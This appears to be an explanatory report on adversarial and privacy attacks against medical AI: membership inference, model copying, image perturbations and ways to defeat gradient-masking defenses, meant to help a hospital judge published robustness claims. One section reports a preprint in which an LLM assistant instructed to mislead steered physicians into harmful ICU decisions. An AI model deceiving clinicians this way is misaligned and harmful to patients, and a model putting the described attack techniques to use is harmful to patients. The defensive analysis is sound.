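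In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. The attacker submits the record to the model. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the record was in the training data.

The attacker needs a comparison to know what counts as unusual. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a common method in which the attacker trains shadow models on their own data. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can learn how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. Suppose the triage tool scores a patient's X-ray at 0.98. If shadow models trained with that X-ray give it an average score of 0.97 and those trained without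 it average 0.80, the patient was probably in the tool's training data.

If a model was trained only on patients at an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was in the training data discloses that person's diagnosis. If it was trained on a general collection of chest X-rays, the same finding may reveal little more than that the person once had a scan at a participating hospital. Models trained on small hospital datasets carry a higher risk because they tend to memorize more about each patient.

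An attack can have a low average success rate and still leave some patients almost completely exposed. For example, an attack on 1,000 patients that identifies 10 with certainty and does no better than chance on the other 990 has an average accuracy of 50.5%, which looks harmless.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured individual patients' privacy risk in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026). Imperial College London describes the work as one of the first patient-level privacy audits of medical AI. For some patients the attack succeeded almost perfectly, according to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), a later study that builds on the audit. Nature Asia reports that people with distinctive data were more vulnerable, including those with rare diseases or from racial or socioeconomic groups with few members in the dataset. Patients of the less common gender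 in a dataset were also more exposed. The attacks succeeded more often on larger models, so a manufacturer that replaces its model with a larger one should repeat the audit.

The Technical University of Munich (2026) reports that the researchers recommend assessing each patient's risk before release, strictly controlling access to the model, and using differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any one patient's record can affect the finished model. A different parameter, also called ε, sets this limit. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% confident that a patient was in the data can become at most 73% confident. More noise gives more protection but usually reduces accuracy, so hospital B should ask how well the protected model performs, particularly on small patient groups.

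Memorization can also harm patients without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* reports that including a patient's old records in the training data shifted the model's predictions on that patient's new records, even when the patient's health had changed. If the triage tool was trained on B's own archive, it might misread a returning patient's new X-ray because earlier ones showed a healthy lung.

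In a training-data extraction attack, the attacker prompts a language model until it repeats text from its training data word for word, which can expose patient records the attacker never had. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorize rare and unique passages far more often than common text. A note about an unusual illness is therefore more likely to leak than a routine one.

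### Copying a model to attack it

An attacker can also steal a model by submitting many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy on the pairs. At hospital B, an intruder at the gateway could record these pairs without submitting anything, because the tool's inputs and outputs pass through the gateway. At the Mayo trial's volume, the intruder could collect about 22,900 pairs in five months.

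The copy can then serve as the surrogate for a black-box attack. Attacks transfer better from a surrogate that resembles the target, so a success rate measured with a poor surrogate may underestimate what this intruder could do.

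## Working out how a wrong output could change a diagnosis or treatment

The 60% from hospital A measures changed outputs, which harm a patient only if they also change what the staff do. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Sebin (2026) divide the route from vulnerability to harm into five stages. For example, at hospital B, an intruder takes over the gateway (vulnerability), and the triage tool misses a collapsed lung (model behavior). Nobody moves the X-ray up the queue (staff response), so the doctor treats the patient hours late (decision). By then the patient's breathing may have worsened (harm).

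Most attack studies examine only the model's behavior. Sebin and Sebin point out that adversarial imaging studies can identify important hazards without showing that anyone was harmed in routine care. They also warn that correct outputs can cause harm, for instance by producing more referrals than a hospital can handle.

### Four workflows

The same wrong output has different consequences depending on how a hospital uses the model.

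| Use of the output | Step that could catch the error | Harm from a false negative | Harm from a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue ordering | The radiologist reads the image in its ordinary turn | Late diagnosis | Other urgent patients wait longer |
| Second reader | The radiologist's own reading | The radiologist accepts the all-clear and misses the disease | Unnecessary scans, biopsies or treatment |
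| Automatic rule-out | None before the report goes out | A sick patient receives a normal report | The radiologist reads an image that could have been skipped |
| Treatment planning or dosing | A clinician reviews the plan or dose | Too little treatment | Too much treatment |

When an AI tool sets the order in which X-rays are read, an attacker can delay a patient's diagnosis without altering that patient's image. Suppose the attacker makes the tool flag 20 clear X-rays just before one showing a collapsed lung arrives. If the radiologist reads flagged images in order of arrival and needs three minutes for each, the patient with the collapsed lung waits an extra hour.

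When a radiologist and a model both read an image, the effect of a wrong output depends partly on when the radiologist sees it. A radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the output can compare the two. One who sees the output first may search the image less carefully, or search it for whatever the model reported.

Automatic rule-out makes false negatives far more dangerous than false positives. A false positive sends the X-ray to a radiologist, who can correct the error. A false negative is caught only if a doctor doubts the normal report, a spot check finds the error, or the patient returns when the symptoms get worse.

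### Counting affected patients at hospital B

Hospital B takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year. Suppose 2% of them (400) show a collapsed lung, and the tool detects 90% of those (360). An intruder alters the tool's copy of 50 of the 360, and 60% of the 50 flip, so 30 alerts vanish. If radiologists then miss or delay 20% of the 30 patients, the attack affects 6:

patients affected = images attacked × attack success rate × share not caught = 50 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6

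If B used the tool for automatic rule-out, no radiologist would read the 30 X-rays, and the attack would affect all 30 patients.

Each input is an assumption:

- Every X-ray belongs to a different patient.
- The intruder attacks 50 images. No record of real attacks supports this or any other number.
- All 50 are collapsed lungs that the tool would have detected. An intruder choosing at random would hit one in only 1.8% of attempts, and would have to alter about 2,800 X-rays to reach 50.
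- The 60% applies to collapsed lungs, although hospital A's headline gives no separate rate for them.
- Radiologists miss or delay 20%. This figure is invented, and it combines two outcomes of very different severity.
- In automatic rule-out, the tool's failure to find a collapsed lung is enough to clear the X-ray. A real product might also look for other diseases and send the image to a radiologist because of one of those.

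The number of affected patients depends heavily on the share not caught. With everything else unchanged, 5% would mean one or two patients, and 50% would mean 15. The attack method matters less. An intruder who simply deleted the priority from the HL7 message would succeed all 50 times, and with 20% not caught, that would affect 10 patients instead of 6.

The tool also misses 40 collapsed lungs a year without any attack. If radiologists miss or delay 20% of those too, 8 patients are affected in a year without an attack and 14 in a year with one. With automatic rule-out, the attack raises the total from 40 to 70. B would therefore have a strong reason to reject automatic rule-out at 90% sensitivity even if nobody attacked the tool.

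An affected patient may not be harmed. A small collapsed lung can heal without treatment, while a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and the other lung, can kill quickly. To work out the number of injuries among the 6 affected patients, B's staff would need to know how severe the cases were and how long each patient waited.

### Altered mammograms and five radiologists

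The calculation assumes the radiologist opens an unaltered X-ray. An intruder who gains access to the image before it reaches the router could remove signs of the disease from both copies.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested changes of this kind on mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (*Nature Communications*, 2021). They trained a breast cancer model on images from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, then built one generative network to remove cancerous tissue from a mammogram and another to insert it.

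| Test images | Correct before the attack | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, with tissue removed | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer, with tissue inserted | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| All | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The attack's overall success rate of 69.1% understates the danger to patients with cancer because it mostly reflects images without cancer, which outnumbered the detected cancers by seven to one. After the attack, the model still detected cancer in 2 of the 74 images with cancer.

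The model's answers were wrong for the patient, often because it correctly read the altered image. When the researchers labeled each altered image by what it had been altered to show, the model's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. A more accurate model would probably offer no protection, because it would read the forged content more reliably.

Five breast radiologists, with less than a year to 14 years of experience, then looked at 436 images, half of them altered. They marked each one as real, not real or unsure. They recognized between 29% and 71% of the altered images and accepted between 61% and 100% of the real ones.

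Training did not reliably help the radiologists recognize altered images. The researchers showed them 100 real images beside the altered versions, then tested them on a new set. Two radiologists recognized more of the altered images than before and two did about as well, but the least experienced recognized only 27%, down from 44%. One of the two who improved also accepted fewer of the real images as genuine, 49% compared with 65% before training.

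Zhou and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so these percentages cannot replace the 20% in hospital B's calculation. The radiologists in the lung CT trial by Mirsky and colleagues did make diagnoses, and they missed 90% of the cancers that had been erased from the scans. If B's radiologists missed erased collapsed lungs at the same rate, the attack would affect 27 of the 30 patients instead of 6. The rate at B may differ, though, because a collapsed lung looks nothing like a nodule on a CT scan, and the patient's breathlessness might prompt a second look.

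### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

A radiologist with a clean image can overrule the model, but wrong advice makes a correct reading less likely. The Daily Beast's *How AI Could Lead to Inaccurate Breast Cancer Exams* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists with more than 15 years of experience chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For less experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

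Those figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping. A study in *JAMA* also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 61.7% with a deliberately biased model. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 percentage points lower than without AI, even though the explanations showed that the model had relied on irrelevant information.

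The drop from 73% to 61.7% is a net loss of about 15% of the correct diagnoses. If hospital B used its tool as a second reader and the same share applied, the 30 wrong all-clears would cause about five misses beyond any the radiologists would have made alone. This estimate is rough because the clinicians in the study were diagnosing different conditions and had more than an X-ray to work from.

Wrong AI answers can mislead even doctors trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received error-free answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*,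 the preprint of the trial, adds that it took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or from a radiologist.

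### An AI assistant instructed to mislead

Most of these experiments simply showed clinicians the wrong advice. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint from October 2026 that has not yet been peer-reviewed, describes a randomized experiment with an assistant instructed to steer physicians toward harmful choices. In the experiment, 225 physicians from 42 countries assessed simulated cases of intensive care patients with brain injuries or other neurological emergencies. The same underlying model was instructed either to follow expert consensus or to mislead, and the physicians did not know which instructions it had.

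| Outcome | Consensus instructions | Misleading instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices at the targeted decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Only 2 suspected manipulation, and greater experience gave no clear protection.

The effect is large, but the comparison is with a helpful assistant, so the gap does not show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. Yesil attributes the effect to persuasive dialogue, while Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes written cases with AI advice attached. If fixed advice was enough to produce the effect, a hospital could not solve the problem by removing the chat function.

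The attacker in this experiment controls the assistant's instructions. At a hospital, that attacker could be the supplier, an IT administrator or an intruder with the administrator's password. Someone who can only hide a sentence in a referral letter has much less control, so the 49% figure should not be applied to that person.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that physicians can also improve on poor advice. They first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions, with advice in one of three forms.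 Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

The two results are compatible. The sepsis system's errors were accidental, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that its weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case. An assistant instructed to mislead can choose the errors that sound most reasonable. A hospital whose doctors have corrected a model's accidental mistakes should therefore not assume that they would also correct deliberate ones.

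Patients using a model alone are probably more vulnerable to wrong answers than clinicians are. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used a skin-diagnosis tool that explained its answers. Wrong answers had much less influence on participants with more clinical training, but still had some. A patient who checks a mole with a phone app has no such training and may be the only person who sees the result.

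None of these experiments tested the situation at hospital B, where the tool's error is failing to flag an X-ray. A radiologist might treat an unflagged X-ray as probably normal, or might not notice the missing flag and read the image as usual. The 20% is therefore a guess until B's staff measure it.

### Radiotherapy outlines and plans

*Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* points out that a wrong outline in radiotherapy can leave a tumor with too little radiation or a healthy organ with too much. A model can cause either harm by leaving out part of a structure. A missed part of a tumor may receive too low a dose, and the planning software may not protect a missed part of the spinal cord.

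Attack studies on segmentation usually report how far the outline moved, which is a poor guide to how much the radiation dose would change. *Nested-block self-attention for robust radiotherapy planning segmentation* (2021) compared a model's outlines of organs in the head and neck with those drawn by hand. The editing the model's outlines needed ranged from 16% for the spinal cord to 49% for the mouth cavity, but the dose to each organ differed by less than 2 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), which was within tolerable limits.

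Those were ordinary errors, but an attacker could place an error where it matters most. Suppose the dose at the edge of a tumor falls by 3 gray per millimeter. An organ outline misplaced there by 3 mm could hide a difference of 9 gray, while the same mistake in a region of even dose would change almost nothing. If a study reports only the Dice score, readers cannot tell which of these errors occurred.

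A physician's review of the outlines is the main step that could catch such an error. *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy* (2024) calls checking automatic outlines an unmet need and presents a model that flags faulty ones. The model detected various types of error with high accuracy, but the researchers generated those errors at random. An attacker who knew the smallest error the model could detect would try to introduce a smaller one.

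Attacks can also target treatment planning. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) presents a planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. Here the actions are adjustments to the planning software's settings. The researchers ran a white-box FGSM attack on the planner's input and compared the planner's robustness with that of their earlier one.

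The earlier planner always picked its top-rated action, which made the gradient almost zero for every input. A standard FGSM attack relies on that gradient, so it had almost nothing to work with. This is another case of gradient masking, and it could make the comparison misleading.

The attack targets the choice of settings. It could harm a patient only if the planning software turned those settings into a worse dose and the clinicians approved the plan. A test of patient risk would therefore need to compare the final approved doses.

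### Sepsis doses

Sepsis models recommend doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave organs without enough blood. Too much fluid can cause fluid in the lungs and respiratory failure. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) cites evidence that fluid overload occurs in as many as two-thirds of patients. Because overload also occurs in ordinary treatment, an attacker's excessive dose might not stand out.

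A search in October 2026 found no published attack on a sepsis treatment model. The closest match was *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), which is about models that question patients. It cites work by Lin and colleagues showing that small perturbations at critical moments can make a reinforcement-learning model choose a worse series of actions. The paper concludes that the timing of a perturbation matters as much as its size.

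Timing probably matters for dosing too. A sepsis model makes a new recommendation every few hours, and each dose changes the blood pressure that the model receives next. An attacker who altered one reading as the patient's blood pressure began to fall could do more damage than one who slightly altered every reading. But the next unaltered reading might lead the model or the nurse to correct the mistake. A study that scores each recommendation separately would miss both effects.

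The 2021 sepsis study also calculated the model's confidence in each recommendation. A doctor could use this figure to decide which doses to check, but it comes from the same patient data as the recommendation, so an attacker might be able to alter it too.

### Following harmful advice to the patient

Evidence on how AI advice affects patients' health comes from ordinary use, not from attacks. Sebin and Sebin describe a language model used in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and 67 of the recommendations appeared in the final patient notes. In 118 visits (8.0%), an existing risk to the patient was fully removed. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators linked no serious adverse events to the model.

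Both the 7.8% and the trial's result are needed to judge the risk, because a model can give harmful advice without causing many injuries. The trial's result still offers little reassurance about an attack. In ordinary use, a model's good advice can offset its bad advice across thousands of patients, but an attacker could choose a few patients and give them only bad advice. Fourteen days is also too short to reveal the harm from a missed cancer.

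Adverse event reports cannot establish how often a model's errors harm patients. Sebin and Sebin found that 16% of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning described actual harm. The reports do not show how many patients used the devices safely, and they rarely separate the model's contribution from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

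## Checking what a published attack study measured

The estimate of affected patients at hospital B depends on the 60% from hospital A, so any flaw in A's test also affects the estimate. B's staff can look for such flaws by answering seven questions in order.

| Question | How the risk looks if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Had the model learned the clinical task, and was it accurate on unaltered images? | Usually too large |
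| Could a real attacker have the assumed knowledge and access? | Too large |
| Was the attack strong enough? | Too small |
| Did the researchers also test random noise of the same size? | Too large |
| Did clinicians judge whether the changes were visible? | Too large, if a clinician would see the altered image |
| Were the test patients absent from the training data? | Too small or too large |
| Does "success" mean an error that the attack caused and that matters to patients? | Usually too large, but a serious error can also be hidden |

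If the researchers gave their attacker unrealistic access but ran a weak attack, the first flaw overstates the risk and the second understates it, so nobody can tell whether the real risk is higher or lower than the published figure.

### 3,500 configurations, but no diagnostic model

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks on images of skin, tissue and retinas, and on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection with 14 labels per image. Four were convolutional networks, which build on small local patterns, and three were transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. They ran seven attacks at five perturbation budgets, using each network as a surrogate against every network of its type, for a total of 3,500 configurations.

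On CheXpert, black-box attacks had an average success rate of 52.8% against the convolutional networks and 100% against the transformers. Across all configurations, success had almost no correlation with how similar the altered image was to the original (−0.11, where 0 means no linear relationship).

However, according to the methods section, the models had weights from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and ran "in inference mode without fine-tuning". The paper describes no training on medical images, so if its description is accurate, the study attacked networks that had never learned to diagnose anything. The paper also gives no accuracy on unaltered medical images.

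Curl and colleagues count every input that the model gets wrong after the attack as a success, even if the model was already wrong. A model that guesses at random is wrong 80% of the time with the five retinal classes, 86% with the seven skin classes and 89% with the nine tissue classes, so an attack that did nothing to such a model would still have a high success rate. CheXpert has no comparable baseline, because an X-ray can have several labels and the paper does not define when a set of answers counts as wrong.

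The results fit this explanation. If most of the errors were there before the attack, changing the budget or the method would make little difference. Black-box success against the convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Six of the seven attacks had black-box averages between 80.5% and 81.4%, although some were designed to transfer better than others.

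Counting existing errors as successful attacks could also produce the near-zero correlation between image similarity and attack success. A larger perturbation budget makes the image less similar to the original, but it can't raise much a success rate that is mostly existing errors. The advice to report visibility alongside success is still sensible, but this correlation is weak evidence for it.

The seventh attack, Ensemble, reached 92.3% in the black-box setting. It combined gradients from all the networks of one type, which would include the target. If so, the attacker had access to the target model, which a black-box attacker should not have.

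The 52.8% therefore can't be read as the share of chest X-ray diagnoses that an attacker would change. But white-box attacks succeeded more often than black-box ones, which suggests that the perturbations affected the networks' outputs. Measuring how much would require running the same networks on the unaltered images. Others could do this, because Curl and colleagues have posted their code.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, before and after AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. On small chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 73.9% for models trained to resist attacks, and to 0% for models that relied on easily reversed patterns in the images.

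### Who the attacker was, and how hard the attack tried

A successful white-box attack doesn't show what an outsider could do, but a failed one can be reassuring. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but that the reverse does not hold. It advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how any defense works, because a manufacturer can't count on keeping the design secret.

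Many studies of attacks on X-ray models report only the worst case, in which the attacker has full access to the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2021, and only five tested an attacker with less access. All 16 used a single collection of X-rays, and nine tested a single network design.

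An attack that fails is reassuring only if it was strong, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone. The 2026 study *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* handles this openly: it used only FGSM and a short version of PGD, and cautions readers not to treat the results as a comprehensive assessment. B's staff can spot many weak attacks from the published numbers:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step.
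- A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it raises the success rate, the researchers stopped too early.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate, because it allows every change that a smaller one allows.

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every X-ray into the same plain gray image, so the model would have to give every patient the same answer. If the model can still tell sick patients from healthy ones in a test at that budget, the attack has missed perturbations that must exist. Wasserman's collapsed-lung model was still 80.5% accurate at 0.32, which is close enough to 0.5 to justify testing it with a different attack.

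Ghamizi and colleagues found a similar warning sign in their own results. When they raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the share of X-rays for which the model's top answer was correct rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attack that leaves only 3.84% correct at 0.5/255 is also allowed at 4/255. The researchers suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. The attack may also have been directed at labels other than the top one.

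### How a defense can hide its gradients

A defense can cause gradient masking, the problem that made the malaria model tested by Hasan and colleagues appear to resist FGSM. When a defense hides the gradients, PGD can fail too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways this happens and how to get around each.

Suppose the manufacturer of B's tool adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the model processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel, so it leaves the image unchanged and the tester records a success rate of 0%.

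A better attack passes the image through the rounding step as usual, but calculates the gradient as if the step were not there. This works because the rounded image is close to the original. With a budget of 0.01, about a tenth of the pixels are near enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each of those jumps by 0.1. In the simplified version of B's tool, which had 50,176 pixels and an average weight of 0.001, the score moves by

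50,176 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.50

The shift was also 0.50 without rounding. The X-ray whose predicted probability of a collapsed lung fell from 57% to 45% would still end up below the threshold, so the defense added no protection.

Other defenses change the image at random before the model processes it, which makes any single gradient unreliable, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions. A defense can also pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. In that case, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain.

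Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all of which had developers who claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh, within the budgets the developers had set. One of the other two defenses was adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy on a set of everyday photographs at a budget of 0.031. None of the nine tests used medical images, but the rounding example would work the same way on any image.

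Developers can hide gradients without meaning to. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists numerical instability as one cause, and notes that the affected models often remain vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. B's staff can ask the manufacturer for the results of a gradient-free attack. If it succeeds more often than PGD, which uses gradients, the model's gradients are probably hidden.

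Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defense is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense that passes the usual five checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from hidden gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a tester may not have found the right attack yet.

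Attacks designed to defeat the particular defense give better evidence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the papers and source code of thirteen defenses, looked for reasons each might fail, and built attacks around those reasons. If a manufacturer has only run a standard attack with its default settings, B's staff should treat a claim of robustness as unproven.

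### Noise, visibility and repeated patients

A study can separate the effect of an attack from that of ordinary poor image quality only if it also tests random noise. In the skin study by Paschali and colleagues, noise of similar strength lowered MobileNet's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 24 for the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random patterns on each image, since a few tries could miss a harmful one.

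Similarity scores are a poor substitute for a clinician's judgment of whether a change is visible, because they compare whole images and a small change in the wrong place can alter a diagnosis. A very low score can still identify an obvious attack. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes an FGSM attack on mammograms that lowered accuracy by up to 30%, while similarity to the originals fell below 0.2 on an index where 1 means identical. A radiologist would probably reject such an image, but would never see an image altered at hospital B's gateway.

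The same patient can also appear in both the training and the test images. According to *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), ChestX-Ray14 contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four per patient. Suppose researchers randomly assign 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. If a patient with four X-rays has one in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

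When images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, the model looks more accurate than it would be on new patients. It may also be more confident about the test images and so harder to fool, in which case the study would understate the risk. But in a black-box study, a surrogate trained on the same patients as the target may resemble it more closely than a surrogate built by an outsider could, in which case the study would overstate the risk. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

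### Several diseases, disputed labels and unequal errors

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a single "right" or "wrong" may not describe what an attack did to the model's answer. Ghamizi and colleagues tested this with seven models, 18 diseases and three collections of X-rays. They compared the model's k most probable diseases with the k most probable according to the labels:

k-accuracy = number of diseases on both lists / k

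If the top three labels are pneumonia, fluid and an enlarged heart, and the model's top three include only pneumonia and fluid, the 3-accuracy is 2/3. The table shows results for four of the models under white-box PGD with a budget of 1/255 on ChestX-Ray14 X-rays.

| Model's training images | Top disease still correct | Overlap of top three |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Ray14 | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
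| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| All three combined | 4.8% | 32.1% |

The model trained on ChestX-Ray14 looks the most robust when judged by its top answer, but the PadChest model looks the most robust when judged by its top three answers. The test images also mattered. The ChestX-Ray14 model's top answer stayed correct for 34.4% of attacked CheXpert images but only 3.3% of attacked PadChest images.

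Ghamizi and colleagues take the higher top-three figures as a sign that most of the models remain fairly robust. But part of the increase is automatic, because choosing diseases at random from 18 would give 5.6% for the top one and 16.7% for the top three. Also, when an X-ray has only one disease, absent diseases fill the other two places in its true top three, and the formula doesn't determine which ones. The results don't refute the earlier studies in which PGD succeeded almost every time, because the behavior of this study's attack at larger budgets suggests that it was too weak.

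Disputed labels can also distort an attack's measured success rate. Software extracted the ChestX-Ray14 labels from radiologists' reports, and the CheXpert labels can be "uncertain" as well as positive or negative. If a label is wrong, an attack counts as a success when it moves the model from that label to the correct diagnosis, and as a failure when it moves the model to a wrong diagnosis that matches the label. Limiting the test to X-rays on which several radiologists agree would reduce both errors, but it would leave out the borderline cases that an attacker might prefer.

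Some errors also harm patients more than others. Confusing two diseases that share a treatment may do little harm, while missing one that needs urgent treatment can be fatal. Ghamizi and colleagues tried to capture this by steering the attack toward diseases that seldom occur together with the model's original answer. This made the attack stronger, and the top answer of the ChestX-Ray14 model stayed correct in 2.7% of cases instead of 13.8%. Their risk score did not correlate with the usual measures of error, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

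But how rarely two diseases occur together is only a rough guide to harm. An attack that changed a diagnosis of collapsed lung to a disease that often accompanies it would get a low risk score, even if the patient went untreated. For its triage tool, B needs to know what share of collapsed lungs the attack hid.

### What counted as a success

"Robustness" can mean different things in different studies. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two medical imaging studies that are both presented as measuring it. One tested its model against six attack methods, while the other tested how well a model transferred from Chinese to US patients, with no attacker involved.

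Papers also define success differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some count an attack as successful only if the model was right beforehand, while others count any change in the output. If hospital A counted every wrong answer after the attack, its 60% would mean a robust accuracy of 40%. The attack would then have flipped 56% of the correct answers (1 − 0.4/0.9) if the tool was 90% accurate beforehand, but only 20% if it was 50% accurate.

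A high rate can also come from errors that matter little. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, a single pattern added to every skin image pushed most of them into a few classes. Two of those classes were rare in the dataset, so moving images into them changed nearly every answer. If B's tool is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, an attack that made it flag every X-ray would flip about 98% of its correct answers. The attack would not hide any collapsed lungs, but the false alarms would delay care for patients who have one.

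## Judging whether a finding carries over to another hospital

Even a flawless test at hospital A covers only A's X-rays, machines and patients. Whether the 60% tells hospital B anything depends on which of three claims B's staff want to base on it:

- A weakness exists: some small change to an X-ray makes the tool give a wrong answer.
- The attack succeeds at a stated rate: a certain kind of attacker flips 60% of the tool's correct answers.
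- Patients would be harmed: those wrong answers lead to late or wrong treatment.

The table shows what the two hospitals would need to have in common for each claim to carry over.

| Condition | Weakness | Rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, including any local retraining | Must match | Must match | Must match |
| Preprocessing of the image | Matters little | Must match | Must match |
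| Scanners | – | Must match | Must match |
| Patient mix | – | Must match | Must match |
| Alert threshold | – | Must match | Must match |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | – | Must match | Must match |
| Workflow | – | – | Must match |

One successful adversarial example on the same model proves that the model has the weakness, so it hardly matters whose X-ray it was or who could have altered it. Preprocessing can hide the weakness without removing it. Suppose hospital B's software shrinks each X-ray from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of 100 pixels. If a perturbation brightens half the pixels in a block and darkens the other half by the same amount, averaging cancels it. But an attacker who knows about the shrinking can change all 100 pixels in the same direction, and averaging won't weaken that perturbation.

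The success rate is much less likely to carry over. In the simplified version of B's tool, a budget of 0.01 lowers an X-ray's raw score by about 0.5, so the attack hides a collapsed lung only if the raw score was between 0 and 0.5 (a probability of 50% to 62%). If 60% of the detected collapsed lungs at hospital A are in that range, the attack succeeds 60% of the time there. If B's machines produce clearer images and only 30% are in that range, the same attack on the same model succeeds 30% of the time.

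The range of vulnerable scores depends on the alert threshold. If hospital B flags X-rays at 40% instead of 50%, the vulnerable X-rays are those scoring between 40% and 52%. The X-ray whose score dropped from 57% to 45% in the earlier example would still be flagged.

Harm also depends on how the hospital uses the tool. At the same success rate, the hypothetical attack on hospital B affected 6 patients when the tool set the order of the queue and 30 when it ruled out disease automatically.

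### A cancer model at an unseen hospital

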